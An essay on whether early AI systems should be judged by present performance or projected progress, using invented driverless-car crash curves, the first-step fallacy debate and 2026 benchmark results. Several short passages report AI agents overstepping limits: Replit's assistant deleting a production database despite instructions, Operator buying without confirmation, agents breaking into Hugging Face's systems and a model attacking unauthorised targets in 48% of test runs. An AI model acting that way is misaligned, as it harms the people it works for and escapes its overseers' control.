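# Judging Early AI Systems by Present Performance or by Projected Progress

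## What it means to judge an AI system early

People often have to decide what to do about an AI system before it has much of a record. A city decides whether to let driverless cars carry passengers, a company whether to give a language model access to its databases, and an army whether to buy a weapon that selects its own targets. In each case the system is *nascent*, meaning that it is still changing quickly and has not been in real use long enough to show how it will perform. Developers may fix its early failures within a year, or the failures may be permanent. People have long disagreed about how to judge such a system, and how much its rate of improvement should count alongside its present performance.

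### An invented car

Consider an invented driverless car that has one injury crash in every 10,000 miles. Human drivers on the same streets have about one in every 265,000. The human figure is real. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers where it operates, based on police records with an allowance for crashes that nobody reported. (Waymo's own cars, at 0.67 per million, are far past the stage of the invented one.)

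The invented car is therefore about 27 times as dangerous as a human driver. Its crash rate must halve 4.7 times to match that of humans, which takes just under five years if it halves every year and about eight years if each halving takes 20 months. If the rate falls for a while but levels off at one crash per 100,000 miles, the car never matches them. The table shows the miles between injury crashes in all three cases, assuming that in the last one the excess over the final crash rate halves every year.

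| Future | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate halves every year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Crash rate halves every 20 months | 10,000 | 15,000 | 23,000 | 35,000 | 80,000 | 279,000 |
| Crash rate levels off | 10,000 | 18,000 | 31,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 | 97,000 |

All three cars perform the same today, so counting their current crashes more carefully won't distinguish them. Even after a year, two of them would be hard to tell apart. Over a million miles at the one-year rates, the car that halves its rate every year would have about 50 injury crashes and the car that will stall about 55, but chance moves a count of that size by about seven either way. After three years, the car that will stall has a lower crash rate than the car that halves its rate every 20 months. After five years, those two have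 equal rates again, though the one still halving its rate is three years from matching humans and the other is no longer improving.

### Why the curves look alike at first

Growth is *exponential* when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, and the time it takes to double is its *doubling time*. A crash rate that halves every year means that miles between crashes double every year. With a starting distance M₀ and a doubling time d, the distance after t years is

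M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/d).

An *S-curve* looks like this early on, then slows and levels off. Its commonest form is the logistic curve,

M(t) = L / (1 + a·e^(−kt)),

where L is the ceiling, k sets the early rate of growth and a sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts. The stalling car follows this formula exactly, with a ceiling of 100,000 miles and a equal to 9. Growth is fastest at the *inflection point*, halfway to the ceiling, which this car reaches after a little over three years. Until then it gains more miles each year than it gained the year before, just as an exponential would.

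An S-curve resembles an exponential early on because the 1 in the denominator hardly matters far below the ceiling, and without it the formula is a plain exponential, (L/a)·e^(kt). The S-curve falls below that exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, which no realistic measurement would pick up. At 10% it is 10%, and at the inflection point it is half. Early data can therefore determine k and the ratio L/a but barely constrain L, since doubling both L and a gives almost the same early curve. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with S-curves, makes the general point that data from the growth phase hold little information about whatever will slow the growth. A LessWrong post, *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, illustrates this with five curves that start with the same value and slope and differ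 only in how the slowing sets in. Four level off at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, and the fifth never levels off.

More or cleaner data from the same early part of a growth curve may not improve a forecast. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, found that a fit to points left of the inflection may fail completely or have very wide errors, and that a few points spread along the whole curve help more than many at one end. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 figures up to 29 March 2020, when lockdown had already begun to bend the curve. The model matched the past well, but its possible trajectories ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth, and it gave only a 26% chance that active cases would peak under the existing measures. (They did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March,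 so the outcome doesn't refute the estimate.) The researchers then repeated the exercise with simulated data that had no errors or gaps, and the possible trajectories still varied widely. Epidemiologists know the main things that stop an epidemic, but nobody has an equally settled account of what would stop AI from improving.

The same ambiguity has produced a dispute over language models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR reads its own data as exponential. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,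 it rejects the logistic fit because it has seen no slowing and because, with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues concede that data alone cannot rule out either reading, so they add an argument about mechanism. Several S-curves multiplied together, each rising as the one before it flattens, can look like a single exponential. They think training models to reason step by step became a new source of progress in this way as the gains from increasing model size diminished. If that is right, the exponential lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. The invented car could have improved in the same way, through better cameras for two years and better planning software for the next two.

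### What a crash rate leaves out

Even a perfect forecast of the car's crash rate would predict only one number. People who call a system "good" may mean several different things, and a system can easily be good in one sense but not in another.

*Capability* is what a system can do under test, usually scored by its average or typical success. *Reliability* is how consistently it succeeds at what it can do. Suppose two versions of the car each attempt 100 junctions repeatedly and succeed 90% of the time. One always fails at the same ten junctions, while the other fails one time in ten at every junction. Their capability scores are identical, but only the first has specific bad junctions that an operator can route it around. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores this kind of consistency for AI agents, which are language models that carry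 out tasks by using software tools. The score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. The car with ten bad junctions would score 1 and the other 0.64. Real agents fall somewhere in between. METR reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, given tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

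*Safety* is how rarely a system causes harm in a stated setting, including harm it does while working as designed. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) gives the standard example of a reliable but unsafe system, a chemical plant that turns out its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. A system can also be safe but unreliable. For example, a hypothetical car that pulls over whenever it is unsure may hurt almost nobody but rarely reach its destination. A low rate of harm does not show how severe the harm is, because a count of injury crashes gives a bruised wrist and a death equal weight. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the severity of the result, and keep this figure out of their overall reliability score. An average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage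 in the remaining 1%.

A *component* is one part of a system. In the car, the components include sensing, prediction of what other road users will do, planning, and the remote staff who help when the car gets stuck. If the planner brakes too late, the car can hit a pedestrian even though its cameras spotted them and its brakes worked as designed. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system. Her example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people responsible for ship design, harbour design, scheduling and operation had each made sensible decisions given the information they had, but none of them could see how those decisions would combine.

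All these properties depend on the system's *operating domain*, meaning the places, conditions and tasks in which it is meant to run. The term comes from a standard for automated driving, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, and it covers weather, geography, time of day and the kind of road. The domain affects both how well the invented car performs and the human crash rate it has to match. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If the car had the same crash rate in both cities and that rate halved every year, it would match San Francisco's drivers in about 3.9 years and Phoenix's in about 5.7.

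Guidance from the University of York asks a developer to show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, that it notices when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control back to a human driver. A developer who cannot show this may have to narrow the domain further. Changes to the domain make trends in the car's safety record harder to interpret. If the car is barred from driving on wet nights, its crash rate may drop even though the car is no better. An improving car can also seem to get worse when it is allowed into a harder district.

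### Two errors and four decisions

Anyone who judges an early AI system can go wrong by dismissing one that will soon be good or by trusting one that is not yet safe.

Solar power is the standard example of the first error. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, describes how the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted year after year that growth in solar installations would level off, but it continued. The post ranks the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data first among such mistakes, because the next model released did not fit the plateau. That is a little harsh, since they had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast, but it shows how quickly an apparent plateau can become outdated.

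For the second error, Rabanser and colleagues collect cases of agents that had looked capable in their makers' assessments. The software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that acts on websites for its user, made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses advice that was illegal to follow.

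Trusting an AI system too early is a mistake about the system as it is now, while dismissing it is a mistake about what it will become, so guarding against one error doesn't have to mean risking the other. A city could make both with the same self-driving car by letting it drive unsupervised this year, before it is safe, and making no plans for the year when it drives better than humans.

People take three broad positions. Some judge a system by its performance so far, and would keep the hypothetical car off the road until its record is close to that of human drivers. Others judge it by where it is heading, because the effects of a decision last for years and the car will change in that time. Still others would test the complete car, including its remote staff, on the streets where it will run, because averages and trends can't show how the parts will work together there.

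These positions conflict less often than the arguments suggest, because the people arguing often face different decisions. An official deciding whether to release the car to passengers this month needs its crash rate this month, since later improvement will not help anyone it injures in the meantime. If the official is deciding how to restrict the car, say to a dozen streets in dry daylight, the useful evidence is how it performs on those streets in those conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the American standards agency, likewise ties the decision to deploy to context and to the relative risks, costs and benefits.

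An investor deciding whether to *fund* the developer cares mostly about how fast the system is improving and can lose no more than the stake. For people who need to *prepare*, the problem is lead time. If a retraining scheme for taxi drivers takes four years to set up, a union that waits for proof that the car matches humans will start nearly five years late in the fastest of the three futures. To justify starting early, the union needs to know only that the fast future is plausible and that it can afford to do so. Ge and colleagues note that forecasts of AI progress already influence what people study and which careers they enter. An official may keep the car off the road while the union starts retraining drivers for its arrival, even if both accept every number in the table.

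## The case for judging by what a system has shown

People who judge a system by its record may still expect it to improve, but they argue that the record is better evidence than a forecast. The invented car's crashes so far are facts, while any forecast of its crash rate in five years depends on assumptions that nobody can check yet.

Those who hold this view add that AI researchers have a long history of reading too much into early success. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes how such promises attracted funding, which dried up when progress stalled, first in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s.

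### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this mistake the *first-step fallacy* and illustrated it with machine translation. By 1954 researchers had a mechanical dictionary that could replace words in one language with words in another. Bar-Hillel later wrote that the first year's progress had convinced many of them that a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this passage and adds that five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next decade. By the end of that decade, the engineer who had built the first mechanical dictionary called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim".

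The reasoning that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus attacked has four steps:

1. The system can now do part of the task.
2. The rest of the task is the same kind of work.
3. The rest is also no harder, problem for problem, than the part already done.
4. So more work along the same lines will finish the task.

Early success supports only the opening claim. Bar-Hillel complained that researchers solve the easy problems first, so the share they have solved overstates how far they have come. Suppose a task consists of 100 problems, 90 that take a week each and ten that take a year each. A team that starts with the easy ones will have solved 90% of the problems after 90 weeks but done only about 15% of the work.

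The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suspected that the rest of the task might be a different kind of work. His best example was chess. A program could play checkers well by working through moves and replies, sometimes as many as twenty moves deep. Chess has far too many branches for that, yet human players consider fewer than 100 positions before they move. Dreyfus concluded that players first notice which part of the board is interesting and only then calculate. The programs of the day could only calculate, so they did well wherever calculation was enough, and he thought more calculation would not supply the missing ability. He made the same criticism of a definition of progress then current in the field, "displacement toward the ultimate goal", because it would let the first man to climb a tree claim progress towards the moon.

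Dreyfus admitted that disappointing results could have two explanations. Researchers might be on the right path but finding each step harder than the last, as when an object approaches the speed of light, or they might be on a path that could not reach the goal. More money would bring slow progress in the first case and none in the second, but a record of slowing progress fits both. Dreyfus favoured the second explanation. Nearly half a century later, in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) argued more generally that calling something a first step assumes that a successful last step exists, though climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky.

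### Why one good performance misleads

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, lists the first-step fallacy as one of four fallacies about AI. In her view, success at a narrow task need not be a step towards general intelligence, although people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 each in turn as one.

Another of the four is the belief that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at perception and movement. His explanation is that the senses and muscles evolved over a very long time, so people use them without noticing the difficulty, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and feels like hard work. If he is right, an observer who ranks tasks by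 human effort will misjudge how much a system has left to do. A self-driving car that plans a perfect route across a city has done the part a person would find hard, but it still has to perceive the road and respond to it, which by Moravec's account is harder for a machine.

Mitchell takes her next fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then believed the labels. She thinks the names of tests have the same effect. After machines beat people on a test with "reading comprehension" in its title, news headlines said that computers read better than humans. But some systems used statistical shortcuts in the questions to choose right answers without the skill the test was supposed to measure. A system that scores well this way may not do as well in a different setting.

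The fourth is the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites research suggesting that human thought depends on the body and the emotions, and she doubts that anyone can separate pure reasoning from them. This is the weakest part of her case, because even if human intelligence works that way, a machine could reach the same results by other means.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory for a decade, explains why observers keep making such mistakes. He names the error in the title of Brooks (2015), *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. *Performance* is success at one task, and *competence* is the wider ability that such success would indicate in a person. Brooks (2017) points out that people constantly estimate one another's abilities from how they do a particular task. This works well among humans because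 human abilities go together. Someone who can translate a French contract, for example, can almost certainly order dinner in Paris. A machine may have a quite different combination of abilities, or only one.

Brooks saw an example outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side, when an empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. He walked straight at it to make it back up. It tried twice more, and he forced it back each time. Eventually it turned round and left, which he attributed to a remote human stepping in. He had taken about two dozen Waymo rides that year, and he was sure that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a system can drive well in ordinary conditions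 and still fail in a way nobody would expect from a person who drove that well.

### Speed and distance

All of this is compatible with very fast progress, as Steve Newman argues in *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay published by Second Thoughts in late 2024. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had said that if current trends continued, AI would be able to do anything people can do by 2026 or 2027. Newman agreed that progress was astonishing but objected that arrival time depends on distance as well as speed. He compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. If the crossing could be anywhere from 500 to 5,000 miles, knowing the boat's exact speed still leaves the arrival time uncertain by a factor of ten.

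He also explains why the distance is hard to see. Researchers test AI on self-contained tasks with right answers, such as the bar exam, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. Practising law doesn't appear on the chart because nobody can yet set it as a test. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing and seems about to win every other event. Then someone notices that it has never competed with an opponent or a teammate, and it turns out to rely entirely on preprogrammed movements.

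A reader commenting under the essay disputes its examples of what AI couldn't yet do, which included managing a class of eight-year-olds and troubleshooting a failing team. The reader argues that a model given the team's emails and the authority to act might do well, so it lacks access rather than intelligence. That may be true of some of the tasks. But until a model has that access, nobody knows what it would get wrong, and Newman thinks people leave out these unseen failures when they judge how far AI still has to go.

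### Two forecasts

Around 2015, self-driving cars seemed close. Mitchell cites a prediction in *The Guardian* that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and one in *Business Insider* that ten million self-driving cars would be on the road by then. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. None of these predictions came true. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) checks twenty predictions about self-driving that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

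Driverless cars did arrive, but as ride services. At the start of 2026 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in five American cities and planned to add five more that year. Its injury-crash rate is now well below that of human drivers where it operates. Zoox, owned by Amazon, offered free rides in small parts of two cities. General Motors had shut down its own service, Cruise, in December 2024, and Tesla's paid rides in Austin still had an employee on board. The family car that needs no driver, which most of the early promises described, was still not on sale. It was therefore a mistake to give up driving lessons in 2015, and also a mistake to decide in 2020 that the technology had failed.

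Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the other famous forecast at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. The ten years run out in late 2026, and hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

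In his correction, Hinton concedes much of what the sceptics argue. Software has become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, and many radiologists use it. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with the patient's history, discusses it with other doctors and is responsible for the result. Hinton predicted the future of the whole occupation from progress on the part that was easiest to test. His advice to stop training radiologists was also unusually risky, because if the prediction was wrong, a country that had followed the advice would need many years to replace the missing doctors.

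Brooks's own forecasts can be checked in the same way. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and he has scored them every January since. In July 2026 he retired the long tables, partly because few dated events remain, but he will continue the yearly updates (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He judges that his forecasts held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic. For example, he thought that from 2025 onwards a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from the van to inside the front door, but at the start of 2026 he knew of no such demonstration.

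In most of his entries, however, he predicts only that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast stays correct if the event comes decades later or never, so his score is good evidence against promises of quick progress but weak evidence about when anything will arrive. In one doubtful entry, he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like exactly that, but he did not count it because remote staff help the cars out of trouble.

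Brooks has a reason for this. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, and many asked a human to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. The remote staff are part of the system, and their cost affects whether it can make money. Still, a passenger who rode home with nobody in the front seats could reasonably say that the forecast was wrong. That passenger would be judging the taxi by what it does, rather than by what people meant by "driverless" in 2018, which is the standard Brooks used.

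### How much early success is worth

Early success doesn't guarantee later success, and assuming that it does is the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus went further in 2012, writing that there was no reason to think AI researchers were making progress towards their goal at all. That doesn't follow, because an early success can be evidence of progress without proving that later success will come.

How strong the evidence is depends on how often dead ends begin with the same kind of success. Suppose that one project in five will reach its goal, and that every project that gets there has an impressive early result on the way. If half of the doomed projects have one too, then seeing such a result raises the chance of success from 20% to 33%. If 95% of the doomed projects have one, the chance rises only to 21%, and if 10% do, it rises to 71%. In general, seeing such a result changes the odds of success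 as follows:

odds after = odds before ÷ q,

where the odds are those in favour and q is the share of dead ends that would have shown the same result. Climbing a tree says nothing about reaching the moon because anyone can do it whether or not they have a rocket, so q is 1. Dreyfus's survey of the field amounts to a claim that q was close to 1 for the AI of the 1960s. In game playing, problem solving and translation, he found early success followed by stagnation.

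The AI researcher Seymour Papert thought Hubert Dreyfus had misread the field. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) is a furious reply and in parts merely rude, but three of its objections are good. First, Papert objected that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well they played and how quickly they were improving. Second, Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible computer from the tiny machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do. Third, when one method failed, he treated the problem as unsolvable.

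Papert added that Dreyfus relied on old results. In 1965 Dreyfus emphasized that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, but a newer program beat Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press. Papert also thought outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation. Early aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers spent their careers on one technical problem and had less to show the public.

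*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, a forum post, makes a similar reply to Mitchell. It accepts much of her history but argues that narrow successes do carry over to other problems. Researchers could apply the techniques they developed for chess to other problems that involve searching through a tree of choices, and DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which played Go, to MuZero, which learned several kinds of game. The post also guesses that GPT-3 was about 1% of the way to general intelligence and chess programs about 0.001%. These figures come from a rule of thumb, not measurement, but it is reasonable to claim that a system that does many unrelated things is better evidence of a general method than one that does one thing superbly. The post also agrees with Mitchell that the first-step fallacy is real, since researchers tend to expect their current rate of progress to continue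 when they should expect diminishing returns.

### Which limits have fallen

Sceptics have often named particular things that AI could not do, and many of those limits have since gone.

| Limit | Who named it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Playing even amateur chess | Dreyfus, 1965 | Passed long ago |
| Reading print in varied layouts and typefaces | Dreyfus, 1965 | Passed |
| Understanding a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first course | Brooks, 2017 | Passed, judging by what coding assistants do |
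| Carrying on a conversation | Mitchell, 2021 | Passed for ordinary talk, but lasting memory is still weak |
| Running a city taxi service with no human help | Brooks, 2018 | Not passed |
| Getting around almost any home, including steps | Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory demonstration by January |
| Dexterous robot hands in general use | Brooks, 2018 | Not passed |

Both sides were partly wrong about chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It won largely through the kind of calculation that Dreyfus had thought inadequate, on hardware far more powerful than anything available in 1965. Papert had accused Dreyfus of ignoring that possibility. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo used a neural network to pick out promising moves before it calculated, which is close to the ability that Dreyfus said the early programs lacked. He was right that those programs were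 missing something, but wrong that digital computers could not provide it.

Translation, print reading and conversation also owe most of their progress to neural networks that learn from data, rather than to the hand-written rules of the 1960s. So Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were largely right that the methods of their time would not achieve these goals, but anyone who concluded that the goals were out of reach was wrong. Papert and Marvin Minsky similarly showed in 1969 that the simplest neural networks could solve only a very limited range of problems. Networks with many layers, trained with far more data and computing power, later produced most of the successes of the past fifteen years. The limits that sceptics identify usually apply to a particular method at a particular scale, and may no longer hold when either changes.

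The limits that remain in the table mostly involve physical tasks in untidy places, as Moravec would have expected. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will still be "pathetic" compared with that of human hands after 2036. He points to slow progress so far, but also to a cause. He thinks robot makers are collecting the wrong data and training their machines to learn the wrong thing. In his view, their methods treat a robot like a character in a video game and neglect the forces and inertia that matter when it grips a cup or supports someone getting out of bed. This explanation makes his forecast easier to test than a general doubt about AI. He will have been wrong about both the cause and the date if robots trained by today's methods begin to handle unfamiliar objects reliably in kitchens they weren't trained in.

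## The case for judging by where a system is heading

People who judge an AI system by where it is heading can accept most of the history that sceptics cite, including the failed promises. But they argue that decisions about AI often take years to have any effect, and by then developers will have replaced the system the decision-makers examined.

### Why a verdict on today's system goes out of date

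Suppose a city studies the invented car when it has one injury crash every 10,000 miles, then takes three years to write and pass its rules. When the rules come into force, the car will have one crash every 80,000 miles if its crash rate halves every year, one every 35,000 if the rate halves every 20 months, and one every 47,000 if progress is about to stall. The figure the city studied will be out of date in all three cases, including the stall. The timing argument therefore requires only that the system change a good deal during the delay, not that it improve exponentially.

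Laws, technical standards and defences against misuse can all involve delays like this. Ajeya Cotra, an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discussed the problem with the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in a 2025 conversation for the magazine *Asterisk* (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). She argued that some level of AI capability would be unwise to develop without protective measures, which might take years to put in place. If she is right, work on those measures has to begin while current models still look harmless and tests of those models give no reason to start.

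The city could avoid part of the problem by basing its rule on crash rates instead of on the car itself. A rule that admits any car with fewer than four injury crashes per million miles stays valid however fast cars improve. But the city would still have to set up an inspection service to enforce it, and the right size for that service depends on how many cars will qualify and when.

### Two hard tests

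The most striking evidence for this view comes from recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve all of them. When it released the test in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Two newer models did slightly worse, according to the personal blog ddxgz, but scores then rose very quickly.

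| Model | When in 2026 | Score on ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Some weeks later | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Some weeks later | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By late July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 62.7% |

The figure for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's report on that model. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also gives a much higher figure, 99.9%. Astra's two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features designed by OpenAI that keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.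 Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. On the standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months.

*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%, and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. TecStudio doesn't say which harness was used. If it was the one with OpenAI's features, the score rose 0.1 percentage points from September.

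The people who made the test had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would learn each game less efficiently. But with OpenAI's features switched on, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

Scores in mathematics have risen similarly. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4's 50 problems was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

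Those two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the correction can't account for much of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved about 9% of the sound problems, still far below 97.6%.

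### Faults with known causes

Some present failures are also poor evidence about the future because developers already know what causes them. For example, Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The score was low because the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, as The Decoder explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol, with its reasoning kept and old material summarised, finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

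ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. That is a good reason when ranking systems, but for forecasting it matters that lost memory caused a large part of the failure. Astra's results support this explanation. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the harness with OpenAI's features, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness.

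After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will attack targets without permission. Sol did so 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products. Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran the test and had good reason to train against this behaviour, so this result shows only that Astra behaves well in situations like those in the test.

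Faults can also come back. Narayanan likes to play rock-paper-scissors with each new model and let it go first, so that he wins every time. When he asked one early model why he was so good, it answered that he might be able to read robot minds. The answer missed that players are supposed to move at the same time, whereas in a chat they take turns. Later versions of GPT-4 did much better, which he attributed to extra training about the model's own situation. But the newer GPT-4o answered as if it were human. The reasoning model o3-mini correctly identified that he was choosing his moves to beat it, but still mixed up whose turn it was.

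Cotra thinks many faults may share a cause. In her view, models are already better than people at some tasks, such as certain kinds of coding, but worse at noticing their own mistakes and at learning from a few examples. If they matched people at both, they could correct most of their other errors themselves, and developers wouldn't have to remove failures one by one. Narayanan replied that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. He thought reliability would probably take a long time, though he accepted that it didn't have to.

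### Three ways to look ahead

Even if the future matters more than the present, we still need a way to predict it. The simplest way is to measure progress and extend the trend, as METR does with its time horizons. This works only if there is a trend to extend. In the spring of 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 scores were 0.50%, 0.43% and 0.18%, and anyone who drew a line through them would have predicted no progress.

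Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, had described this weakness a year earlier in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). He accepts that extrapolation is often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do passably. For tasks that AI can't do at all, he thinks extrapolation misleads people into expecting future systems to be today's systems with fewer faults. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers would do well at tasks where a programmer could spell out the rules. Neural networks then learned tasks for which nobody could write rules. Economists later described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write essays and draw pictures. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do has no entry for programming, mathematics or answering questions.

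Erdil makes the same complaint about a well-known estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu takes the 20% of American work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable. That leaves 4.6% of all work. If the cost of those tasks falls by 15%, productivity on them rises by 17.6%, and the whole economy gains about 0.8% over ten years, close to Acemoglu's own figure of 0.7%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a slightly better chatbot, but the calculation leaves out any task that AI learns to do in the meantime.

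His alternative is to start from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do all these tasks. He estimates what should be enough to build a neural network that matches it:

- 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second while the network runs, which is roughly what the brain is thought to perform
- 10²⁴ operations to train it, because a brain working at that rate for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs that many
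- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime
- a learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit that comes from the size of the human genome, which a search could find using far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on the useful computation in all of evolution

Erdil thinks developers already have the computing power and, for most tasks, the data, but lack the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he assumes that the total computation needed for the search lies between what the field has already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵. He treats each of the 15 tenfold increases in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expects the field's total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 increases and gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. He adds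 that the true chance should be higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power, but he doesn't say by how much.

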